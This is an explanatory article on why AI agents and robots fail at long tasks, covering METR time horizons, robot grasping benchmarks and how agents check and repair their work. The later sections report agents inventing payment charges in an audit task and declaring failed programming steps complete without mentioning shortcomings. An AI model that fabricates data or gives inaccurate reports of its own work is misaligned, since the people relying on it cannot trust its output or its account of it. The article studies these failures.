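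A neural network could in theory learn to add a whole list at once instead of number by number. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, for which no such shortcut is known. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two small matrices, and reasoning again helped a great deal. An agent that can run code would handle either task with a short program, so the results matter for work it can't hand over to one, such as reading 400 customer complaints and keeping a consistent record of them.

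### METR's time horizons

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. Its researchers have agents attempt each task several times, then fit a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human working time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the value inside the brackets is zero and σ gives 50%.

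Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In the table, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from METR's 2026 note on the limits of the method, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for GPT-5 from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

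| Model | Measured | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2025 (released 2019) | 2 seconds | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models, new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | |

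The last row uses new tasks, so it does not continue the series above it. By May 2026 METR was warning that too few of its old tasks were long enough to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. However, the new tasks are harder, and the 12-hour figure was very uncertain.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

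A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. METR times people who are new to the project, so an employee who already knows it would also take less than 27 hours.

#### Horizons at 50% and 80%

An agent that fails half the time is useful only if its failures do little damage and are easy to notice. METR therefore also calculates the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that this 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of between 4.5 and 7 hours.

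If each minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be only 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, because ln(0.5) is 3.1 times ln(0.8). The measured gap is larger, which suggests that agents fail some fairly short tasks and succeed at some long ones, and that length is only one of the things that make a task hard.

METR calculates both horizons from a single curve, fitted to all the results by adjusting two numbers, h and β. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks. METR can't estimate a horizon at 99% reliability, where rare slips matter most. That would require about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost none broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

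#### Why a longer horizon doesn't show which stage improved

METR records whether a run succeeded, not where it went wrong. Suppose an agent makes five perception errors and five execution errors per 1,000 steps, and any error ruins the task. Its horizon is about 69 steps. Eliminating either kind of error would raise the horizon to about 138 steps.

A short horizon doesn't show which stage is weak either. METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, and gives poor perception as one reason. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs to find out why horizons had grown. They credited greater reliability, better responses to mistakes, better reasoning and better tool use, which cover recovery and most of the four stages.

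### Whether long tasks fail mainly through execution

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models break down when puzzles get longer. Sinha and colleagues argue in response that when models fail at longer versions of simple tasks, they fail at executing the plan rather than at reasoning. Their evidence is that the models in that study followed the right plan for many steps before going wrong.

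The researchers' experiment shows that slips alone can ruin a long task. It doesn't measure how often they ruin real ones, because the researchers removed everything else that could go wrong. Some of the slips are arguably closer to state-tracking errors than execution errors, because the models had the most trouble keeping the total correct.

The task also differs from METR's typical long tasks. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them separately, and a sum of 2,176 numbers can be split up in the same way. A typical long task for METR is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

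#### Failures that depend on the task

METR's results for GPT-5 don't fit a steady accumulation of random slips. If every minute of work carried the same risk, an agent with GPT-5's horizon would succeed in 40% to 63% of its attempts at any task lasting between 90 minutes and three hours. Over the six attempts METR makes at each task, it would succeed every time on at most 7% of these tasks and fail every time on at most 5%. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on about another third.

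Chance slips therefore decided the outcome of only some tasks. On many of the others, GPT-5 either had the ability the task required or lacked it. Lacking it could still be an execution problem, if the agent never performed one of the steps correctly, but the failure would not come from small errors accumulating.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found another case in which errors don't accumulate steadily with task length. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Difficulty rose with length only outside this range. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours.

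Figures from inside companies vary even more with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding jobs on inference software, which runs finished models.

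Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. If their risk of failure per minute were constant, they would complete between 1% and 11% of tasks lasting two to four hours, but the reported rate is 46%. The 12-minute figure supports Naam's point about reliability, but combined with the 46% rate, it also suggests that agents fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. The comparison with METR is less certain because Naam had to reconstruct the models' METR horizons from their scores on another index.

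#### Requirements and facts that agents lose

Unlike the running-total task, realistic long tasks require a model to find facts and remember requests. Agents lost exact figures on OSWorld 2.0, where completion rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, and dropped written requirements in Zeng and colleagues' software projects. Such losses and slips both become more likely as a task grows, so we can't tell from a falling success rate which of them caused the failures.

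A rough calculation suggests that simple slips are not the main problem for strong models. Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task on OSWorld 2.0. If each step were as reliable as one of GPT-5's additions, only about 3% of runs that long would contain a slip. The best agents failed about 80% of the tasks. For slips alone to cause that many failures, they would have to occur about once every 200 steps, some fifty times as often. Operating a computer is harder than adding numbers, so the slip rate is certainly higher than it was for GPT-5's additions. But much of the difference probably comes from misread screens, lost facts and dropped requirements.

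Agents also do badly at some tasks where accumulated slips are unlikely to be the cause. Kwa and colleagues found that, among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on "messier" ones, such as those that gave no clear feedback or required the agent to look for information. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in METR's November update. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent could make no slips in either task and still produce a poor result.

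## Execution in robots: grasping, placing and control

When a software agent sends a click to the right coordinates, the computer registers it, but a robot arm that has located a cup still has to grasp it, and an error of a few millimetres can make it knock the cup over. Stronger robot models lose track of their task much less often than weaker ones, but the difference in missed grasps and slips is smaller.

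### From camera images to movements

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe one that the company Physical Intelligence built for a robot with two arms:

1. The model receives pictures from three cameras (one between the arms and one on each wrist), the positions of the joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso".
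2. A language model that can process images writes the next sub-task, such as "pick up the coffee cup".
3. A smaller network starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, called an action chunk.
4. The arms carry out the chunk at 50 commands per second, and the model takes in new pictures.

Such models learn mainly by imitation. People steer the arms by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded commands.

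The loop resembles a software agent's, but the last step is harder because the arm has to touch things, unlike an automated car, which succeeds by avoiding contact. A small error in position changes what the contact does. For example, fingers that meet a block off-centre push it away instead of gripping it. A picture also doesn't show exactly how slippery a plate is or how hard the gripper must squeeze. The gripper often hides the object from the camera just when precision matters most.

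Delay causes errors too, as it did with the drifting pop-up on the booking site. If a chunk has eight commands and the arm carries out 20 per second, the robot acts on a picture up to 0.4 seconds old. An object moving at 10 centimetres per second travels 4 centimetres in that time. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), a baseline model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts at two static tasks but only 28.8% at two dynamic ones. The tasks involved different objects, so delay may not explain the whole gap. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that developers report speed in incompatible units, which makes delays hard to compare between models.

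Researchers often divide robot failures into semantic and physical ones. Semantic failures, such as taking the wrong object or doing steps in the wrong order, arise in perception or planning. Physical failures include missed grasps, slips, early releases and gradual drift off course. The line is not always clear. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) lists handling the wrong object under both planning and execution, because the plan may name the wrong object or the arm may take it despite a correct plan. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts aiming for the wrong object as a planning failure.

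### Four models on a cheap robot arm

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) tested four models on the SO-101, a low-cost arm with loose joints and imprecise motors. Three were vision-language-action models: SmolVLA, Wall-X and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The fourth, ACT, is an imitation model without language training. Yu and Qiu trained each model on 100 demonstrations per task and ran it 20 times on each of four tasks, for 320 runs across all models. The tasks were moving a pen, putting a pen in a holder, packing snacks into a box and sorting blocks by colour.

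| Model | Success | Semantic failures (share of failed runs) | Execution failures (share of failed runs) | Errors recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 33.8% | 98.1% | 93.4% | 2 of 31 (6.5%) |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 70.4% | 93.5% | 1 of 31 (3.2%) |
| Wall-X | 51.3% | 61.5% | 100% | 8 of 39 (20.5%) |
| π0.5 | 56.3% | 45.7% | 91.4% | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |

The execution share is the average of the shares for unstable grasps and for repeated movements that made no progress. π0.5 had the lowest share of semantic failures, but its execution share was almost as high as the other models'. Yu and Qiu conclude that unstable execution is the main source of failure.

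Shares of failures understate π0.5's improvement over ACT, because π0.5 failed less often. Out of 80 runs per model, semantic failures occurred in 52 with ACT and 16 with π0.5, a reduction of 69%. Unstable grasps occurred in 50 runs with ACT and 32 with π0.5, a reduction of 36%, or about half as large.

The semantic category also includes more than misunderstandings, such as runs in which the robot missed an object and carried on as if it were holding it, a state-tracking error that follows a physical one. The paper describes assigning one main cause to each failed run, but the percentages add up to far more than 100%, so many runs must have more than one label. Colour sorting was meant to test whether the models understood which block to pick, and no model succeeded more than 10% of the time. Yet π0.5 had an unstable grasp in all 18 of its failures on this task and a semantic failure in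 only five.

Recovery explains some of π0.5's lead. When packing snacks, π0.5 recovered from 6 of 12 errors, whereas ACT and SmolVLA recovered from none of their 33. Overall, π0.5 succeeded in 45 runs and ACT in 27. If each recovery led to a separate successful run, they would have succeeded in 37 and 25 without recoveries, so repairing errors would account for about a third of the gap between them. These rates are per error, so they aren't comparable with the 19% of flawed terminal runs that software agents still completed.

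### Missing by less than a centimetre

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) compared ACT with three vision-language-action models on a more capable robot with two arms. The tasks were cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding a pair of shorts. Each model attempted each task 50 times under each of three conditions.

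| Model | Familiar objects and positions | Familiar objects, new positions | New objects, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 72.3% | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| ACT | 48.3% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| RDT-1B | 13.5% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT, the largest of the three vision-language-action models with 7 billion parameters, did worst. This isn't a fair test of size, because Zhang and colleagues trained π0 and ACT separately for each task but the other two on all the tasks together. OpenVLA-OFT averages 97.1% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, so the result does show that a simulated benchmark can be a poor guide to performance on a real robot.

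When objects were in new positions, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B moved the gripper to approximately the right place about 80% of the time, then failed because of a small misalignment. With the sponge, the error was less than a centimetre.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted 180 failures from the real robot and a simulator by the earliest error that led to each:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Missed or misaligned grasp | 32% |
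| Release at the wrong time or place | 18% |
| Drift off course | 15% |
| Not following the instruction | 10% |
| Misjudged position or depth | 9% |
| Movement out of step with the plan | 6% |
| Misunderstood language | 6% |

The first three rows are physical failures and add up to 65%. The two rows about instructions and language add up to 16%. In one of these cases, the robot was told to put the sponge in the pot but started cleaning the dish.

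A physical failure doesn't always begin in execution. Zhang and colleagues attribute missed grasps mainly to noisy depth measurements and inaccurate visual localisation, early or late releases to delay, and drift to accumulated errors and hidden objects. When a robot misses a sponge, the cause can therefore be a grounding error rather than an execution error. An observer usually can't tell which occurred if a single network turns images into joint angles, because the network doesn't output an estimate of the sponge's position.

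### Carrying on with an empty gripper

On LIBERO, a good model succeeds almost every time from a normal starting position. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after a mistake. They ran six models on LIBERO's tasks and used 2,178 of the simulator states that followed failures as new starting points.

In one of the original failures, the robot missed a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate where the bowl belonged. In a later test, a juice carton had fallen on its side, and the robot kept trying to grasp it as if it were upright. The cameras showed the change each time, but the model continued with movements suited to the expected situation.

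The benchmark has three measures. The recovery success rate is the share of starting points from which the model completes the original task. Recovery degradation compares success from states before the failure (M_pre) with success from states after it (M_post):

RD = 1 − M_post / M_pre

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to both numbers to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery consistency is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's recovery rates across tasks.

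| Level | What the robot has to do | Recovery success, range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try the failed action again | 15% to 48% |
| 2 | Adapt the action to an object that has moved | 15% to 26% |
| 3 | Put the object back in a usable state first | 10% to 16% |
| 4 | Clear away something else that is in the way | 0% to 5% |

These figures are averages over LIBERO's four groups of tasks. Even when the robot only had to try again, the best model failed more than half the time. (Seven of the 16 scores published for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are identical, which may be a copying error, so the ranking of those two is unreliable.)

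The contrast with near-perfect scores on ordinary LIBERO exaggerates the effect of a mistake, because the new starting points come only from runs that went wrong. It is fairer to compare starting points before and after the failure in those runs. Depending on the group of tasks, the models succeeded 15% to 38% of the time from states before the failure and 0.3% to 6.7% of the time from states after it, which is still a severe relative drop of 55% to 99%.

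Two models built on video generators had the highest consistency scores, 0.88 and 0.87. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning how actions change a scene makes recovery more stable. But these two models also recovered least often at levels 1 and 2, and a model that never recovered would score a perfect 1 for consistency.

Recovery became less common as Liu and colleagues raised the number of commands the robot carried out between looks from 4 to 32. At 20 commands per second, this increased the time between looks from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds.

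### What more data and larger models achieve

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 327 papers that found robot performance generally follows a power law in data, model size and computation, much like the loss of Waymo's forecasting models. According to the survey, researchers haven't yet established the best model size for a given budget or a reliable link between training loss and task success.

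Variety in training data seems to matter more than repetition. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations per task. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) compared 76 trained models and found that training on more kinds of objects improved success with unfamiliar ones, but each addition helped less than the last. These studies measure how well robots cope with new situations, not how precisely they do familiar tasks.

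Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied precision in a simulator. In their main task, an arm inserts a square peg into a hole, and the clearance between the two ranges from 10 millimetres down to 4. For a given clearance, the success rate SR depended on the number of demonstrations N as follows:

log(1 − SR) = a × log(N) + b

The value of a was −0.72 at 10 millimetres and −0.19 at 4. Ten times as many demonstrations would therefore cut failures by about 81% with the loose fit but only 35% with the tight one. A second formula gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed success rate at clearance P:

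log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

As P approaches c, N grows without limit, so c is the tightest fit the system could ever learn. It changed with the equipment and the training data:

| Set-up | Limit c |
|---|---|
| Standard, with a wrist camera | 2.35 mm |
| Without the wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| With more direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| With less varied scenes | 1.00 mm |

The demonstrations came from scripts. The standard script paused at the hole to correct its alignment and succeeded about 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. The direct script succeeded only about half the time, but Xu and colleagues got a more precise robot by training only on its successes. They believe the pauses made the standard demonstrations harder to learn from, because similar images were paired with different movements. The limits are extrapolations, since no test went below 4 millimetres. Each combination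 of clearance and data had only one training run.

In another of their tasks, in which the arm rolls a ball to a target, a small network hardly improved with more data, while a larger one improved steadily.

The largest datasets belong to companies. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and reports that errors in predicting the next action fall predictably as the dataset grows. Its successor, GEN-1, was trained on half a million hours. According to The Robot Report, the company says GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on average on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, after about an hour of robot data for each result. The company also redesigned the model, so the gain doesn't come from data alone.

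Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms for the project, reports more than 1,800 block stackings and 200 box foldings without human intervention. If attempts are independent, 200 consecutive successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, and 1,800 with a rate of up to about 0.2%. These results are strong evidence of reliability at the two tasks, but the companies chose the tasks, and Generalist AI's *GEN-1* states that the model "does not solve all tasks".

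### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Imitation does not teach a robot what its own mistakes lead to. Pacaud and colleagues note that most robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. A robot that drifts slightly off course can therefore reach a position that never appeared in training, where its next movement is likely to be worse.

Reinforcement learning addresses this by training on the robot's own attempts. Amin and colleagues developed a method called RECAP and used it on folding, coffee-making and packaging tasks. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with a person correcting it, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. An action that brings success closer than this network estimated gets the label "Advantage: positive", and any other action gets "Advantage: negative". The robot's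 model trains on all the actions with their labels. When deployed, it always receives the positive label, so it can learn from bad actions without repeating them.

| Task | Time limit | Result after training on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% success, 50% more completed per hour |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Failures roughly halved, more than twice as many completed per hour |
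| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Over 90% success, failures roughly halved, more than twice as many completed per hour |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many completed per hour |

These are Physical Intelligence's own results on tasks it chose, and they don't show how the robots would do on other tasks. One experiment targeted a single mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often made the earlier model fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time.

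In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The gains ranged from 5 percentage points on a task the robot had nearly mastered to 50 on one involving a cup. *VLRLA* (2026) improved robot performance by adding earlier attempts and their rewards to the model's input, without changing its parameters.

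Training robots on human-guided recoveries from mistakes was less effective. Liu and colleagues recorded 3,184 such recoveries and added them to the training data. Recovery success rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for the GR00T N1.5 model and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, while success on ordinary LIBERO tasks changed by less than one percentage point. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve on the ordinary tasks, but GR00T N1.5 still failed about 13% of them. The recoveries began from failures by several models, so they may not have matched the mistakes each model tended to make.

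### Data, hardware or training?

Physical errors may persist because robots have too little data, their sensors and arms are too imprecise, or their training never includes their own mistakes.

If failures come from a lack of data, more demonstrations should keep reducing them with the same robot and training method. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the demonstrations of folding shorts from 100 to 200, π0's success rate rose from zero to 52%, as this predicts, but the other three models stayed at zero. In the peg task, extra demonstrations helped less as the fit became tighter.

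If hardware is the problem, a person who steers the same arm and sees only its camera images should fail too, but none of these studies reports that test. People did record all 400 SO-101 demonstrations by steering that arm, so it can do the tasks at least some of the time. Physical Intelligence roughly halved failures on its hardest tasks without changing the robot, so the hardware had not caused most of the failures that disappeared. Sensing matters more for fine work, as the wrist camera's effect on the peg task shows.

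If training is the problem, an hour of the robot's own attempts should help more than another hour of demonstrations. The T-shirt experiment comes closest to showing this, because the robot improved without any new demonstrations, but Amin and colleagues did not test how much it would have gained from more demonstrations. They found that two other reinforcement-learning methods barely improved on the earlier model when given the same attempts, so the benefit of a robot's own attempts also depends on how it learns from them.

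Training on the robot's own attempts has the strongest support for everyday tasks that an arm can already do sometimes. For fits with tolerances of a few millimetres, better cameras and cleaner demonstrations look more promising than more data. Researchers could separate the three explanations by training the same robot on equal hours of either new demonstrations or its own attempts, each with and without a wrist camera.

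## Checking and recovery: noticing an error and repairing it

To recover from an error, an agent has to start a check, detect the error, find its cause and fix it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which all four steps went well. The model GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof in Coq, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that n + m equals m + n. It wrote a full proof and ran the compiler, which rejected line 13. The agent worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction, rewrote that step and compiled the proof successfully.

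An agent can fail at any of these steps. An agent filing an expense claim may never read the form back, or may read it back and overlook the wrong amount. It may see that the total is too high but blame the exchange rate instead of the receipt it misread. Or it may trace the error to the receipt and correct the form, but not the summary it has already sent to the manager.

### How repair lengthens the horizon

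The formula for horizon length in the section on long tasks assumed that agents never repair an error. Suppose instead that a step goes wrong with probability e and that the agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do any harm. The surviving error rate is then e(1 − r), and the horizon at success level s becomes:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e(1 − r))

The table shows the result for an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong.

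| Errors repaired (r) | Surviving error rate | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 steps |
| 95% | 0.05% | 1,386 steps |

Raising the repair rate r from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, just as halving the number of errors would. But a high r is hard to reach because it is the product of the success rates of all four repair steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time repairs only 66% of its errors, and its horizon is about 200 steps.

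The formula also treats r as fixed, but the errors a better agent still makes may be harder to notice. If e falls from 1% to 0.1% while r falls from 90% to 50%, the agent makes a tenth as many errors, but its horizon only doubles.

### How ten terminal agents checked their own work

Luo and colleagues measured most of these steps separately for ten models on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, with three runs per task. Three language models read each run and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the benchmark's official tests on it, so they could compare the result of the agent's own check with the result of the official tests.

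The agents started a check in 99.5% of the runs that produced a complete solution. When a check indicated an error, the solution was wrong about 93% of the time. But the checks exposed only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors their checks exposed. A passing check was weak evidence of success, since only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

| Model | First solution correct | Wrong first solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
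|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24.8% | 62.8% | 36.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 25.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |

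Stronger models repaired far more of the errors they detected, but they detected a smaller share of their errors. They aren't necessarily worse at checking, because weak and strong models have different errors to find. A weak model's first solution may not run, while a strong model's wrong solution is more likely to run and give a plausible result.

The detection figures also cover only the first round of checking, and strong models catch many errors later. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong solutions in the first round and repaired 75.5% of those, or 37% of all its wrong solutions. But its accuracy rose from 49.2% to 78.7%, so it must have corrected roughly 58% of its wrong solutions in total. For Qwen3.5-9B, both figures are about 17%. The formula's r, applied to a whole solution, is therefore more than three times as high for GPT-5.5 as for Qwen3.5-9B.

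Across the ten models, the repair rate correlated with final accuracy at 0.98. This doesn't show that better repair causes agents to succeed, because repairs count towards final accuracy, and a model that understands a task well is likely to be better at both solving it and fixing a failed attempt.

### Finding the cause on a desktop

Desktop programs seldom show the source of an error, whereas compilers often identify the faulty line. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied recovery on long desktop tasks, most involving several applications. They collected 619 failed runs by six models and identified the decisive error in each. They then restored the computer to its state at that error or up to 25 steps later, and had the same model continue from there.

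Without a hint, the models noticed the error in 20% to 38% of cases. OpenCUA-72B completes 5% of these tasks from a clean start and GPT-5.5 completes 85%, but the rates at which they noticed errors differed by only 17.5 percentage points. GPT-5.5 recovered in 22% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 24% and OpenCUA-72B in fewer than 1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the strongest models because each model had to recover from its own failures, and GPT-5.5 had failed only 27 times, presumably on the hardest tasks.

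In other trials, Hu and colleagues told the agent that it had made an error, and in some of these they also told it where. This works like oracle substitution for detecting an error and finding its cause. The warning alone produced only about a third of the improvement that the warning and location produced together, so finding the cause was a bigger obstacle than noticing that something was wrong. Repair was also hard, since no model recovered in more than 44% of cases even when told the location.

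The cause of an error can be hard to find when it occurred many steps before the visible mistake. In one task, an agent had to audit a user's subscriptions, but at step 14 it skipped seven real payment records and invented charges instead. It saved the false charges in a memo and, 50 steps later, put them in a draft post. Editing only the post would leave the memo wrong, and the agent still wouldn't have the real figures. When the error had started in another application, agents failed to return to that application in 67% of attempts. The harness kept only the 20 most recent screenshots, and no model recovered without help once the error was 25 steps old.

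### How many failures come from poor checking

*CLI-Universe* (2026) compares checking with other causes of failure. The researchers ran each model twice on every task in Terminal-Bench 2. Codex, running GPT-5.4, then assigned each failed run to whichever of nine causes had contributed most. The causes fell into three classes: execution, coherence (such as losing track of the context) and verification (which includes stopping too early).

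Verification accounted for the largest share of failures in all four leading models (47% to 60%), compared with 27% in the researchers' own 32-billion-parameter model. That model failed most often in execution (44%), and it got stuck repeating a step in 23% of its failed runs.

These are shares of failures, so they could rise even if checking had improved. Success rates for two of the models allow a rough conversion to shares of all runs. The 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 33.4% of its runs, and *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a success rate of 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark.

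| | 32-billion-parameter model | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 33% | 65% |
| Runs that failed in execution | 29% | 6% |
| Runs that failed in verification | 18% | 19% to 21% |
| Verification failures among runs that got that far | 35% | 23% to 24% |

Execution failures fell by about four fifths, while verification failures stayed about as common. Claude Opus 4.6 reached verification far more often and failed a smaller share of the time once there, so its checking improved, but much less than its execution. The estimate is approximate because the two success rates may come from different harnesses and a single AI judge assigned the causes.

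The gap between the two models also reflects more than size. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 2.5%, 4.0% and 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 before any special training, and 10.9%, 23.0% and 33.4% after training on 6,000 successful runs by a stronger model. The larger models were barely better before the training but gained much more from it.

#### Whether strong models skip their checks

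The leading models differed in how their checks failed. Claude Opus 4.6 usually checked its work, but 36% of its failures came from checks too shallow to reveal the problem. For GPT-5.3-Codex, 47% of failures came from an absent or incorrect check, and *CLI-Universe* reports that the model tended to skip checking. That seems to contradict Luo and colleagues' finding that the agents they studied almost always started a check.

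The difference in which runs the two studies count can't explain the conflict. An agent that skips its check in 47% of its failures but in only about 0.5% of all its runs can fail only about 1% of the time, and none of these agents is that reliable. The harness probably doesn't explain the conflict either, since Luo and colleagues used Terminus 2, whose prompt doesn't ask for checks, and *CLI-Universe* mainly used the same one.

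The definitions differ much more. Luo and colleagues counted even a narrow check, such as listing a folder to see whether the output file exists. *CLI-Universe* combines missing and incorrect checks in one category. The models differ too, since Luo and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.5.

Results from a third setting support this explanation. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to install the software behind 51 research tasks so that a chosen experiment would run. In 12 of its 25 failures, GPT-5.3-Codex stopped on its own and treated the task as finished. It had run a meaningful check all 12 times, but the check had the wrong target or was too weak. In one case, it tested a research library by building a small artificial model. The test passed, but the chosen experiment needed another package that the agent had never installed.

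The prompt in that study told agents to run a simple test, so the results can't show how often GPT-5.3-Codex would check without being asked. They do show that the model can run a real check and still miss the error. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Grok 4.20, made only superficial checks in 16 of the 70 failures in which they stopped on their own. Stronger models seem to rarely skip checking altogether but still sometimes check the wrong thing.

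### Noticing a problem and stopping anyway

Newer models are better at recognising unfinished work, although they don't always act on it. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 programming projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's earlier code. The agents had two to four hours per step. The study compared a sample of 2,157 of the agents' final reports with the results of hidden tests.

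In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. In another 26%, it listed failing tests or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The agent cited lack of time as a reason for stopping in only 3% of its reports on failed steps.

| Model | Steps that failed | Steps that failed after the agent reported no shortcoming |
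|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

Failure was noticeably less likely when Claude Opus 5.5 reported success, but a report of success from Grok 4.7 was very weak evidence that it had succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 also admitted to gaps in 68% of its failed steps. Its main weakness in those steps was therefore stopping with time left to attempt a repair, rather than failing to notice that anything was wrong, though it may not have known how to make the repair.

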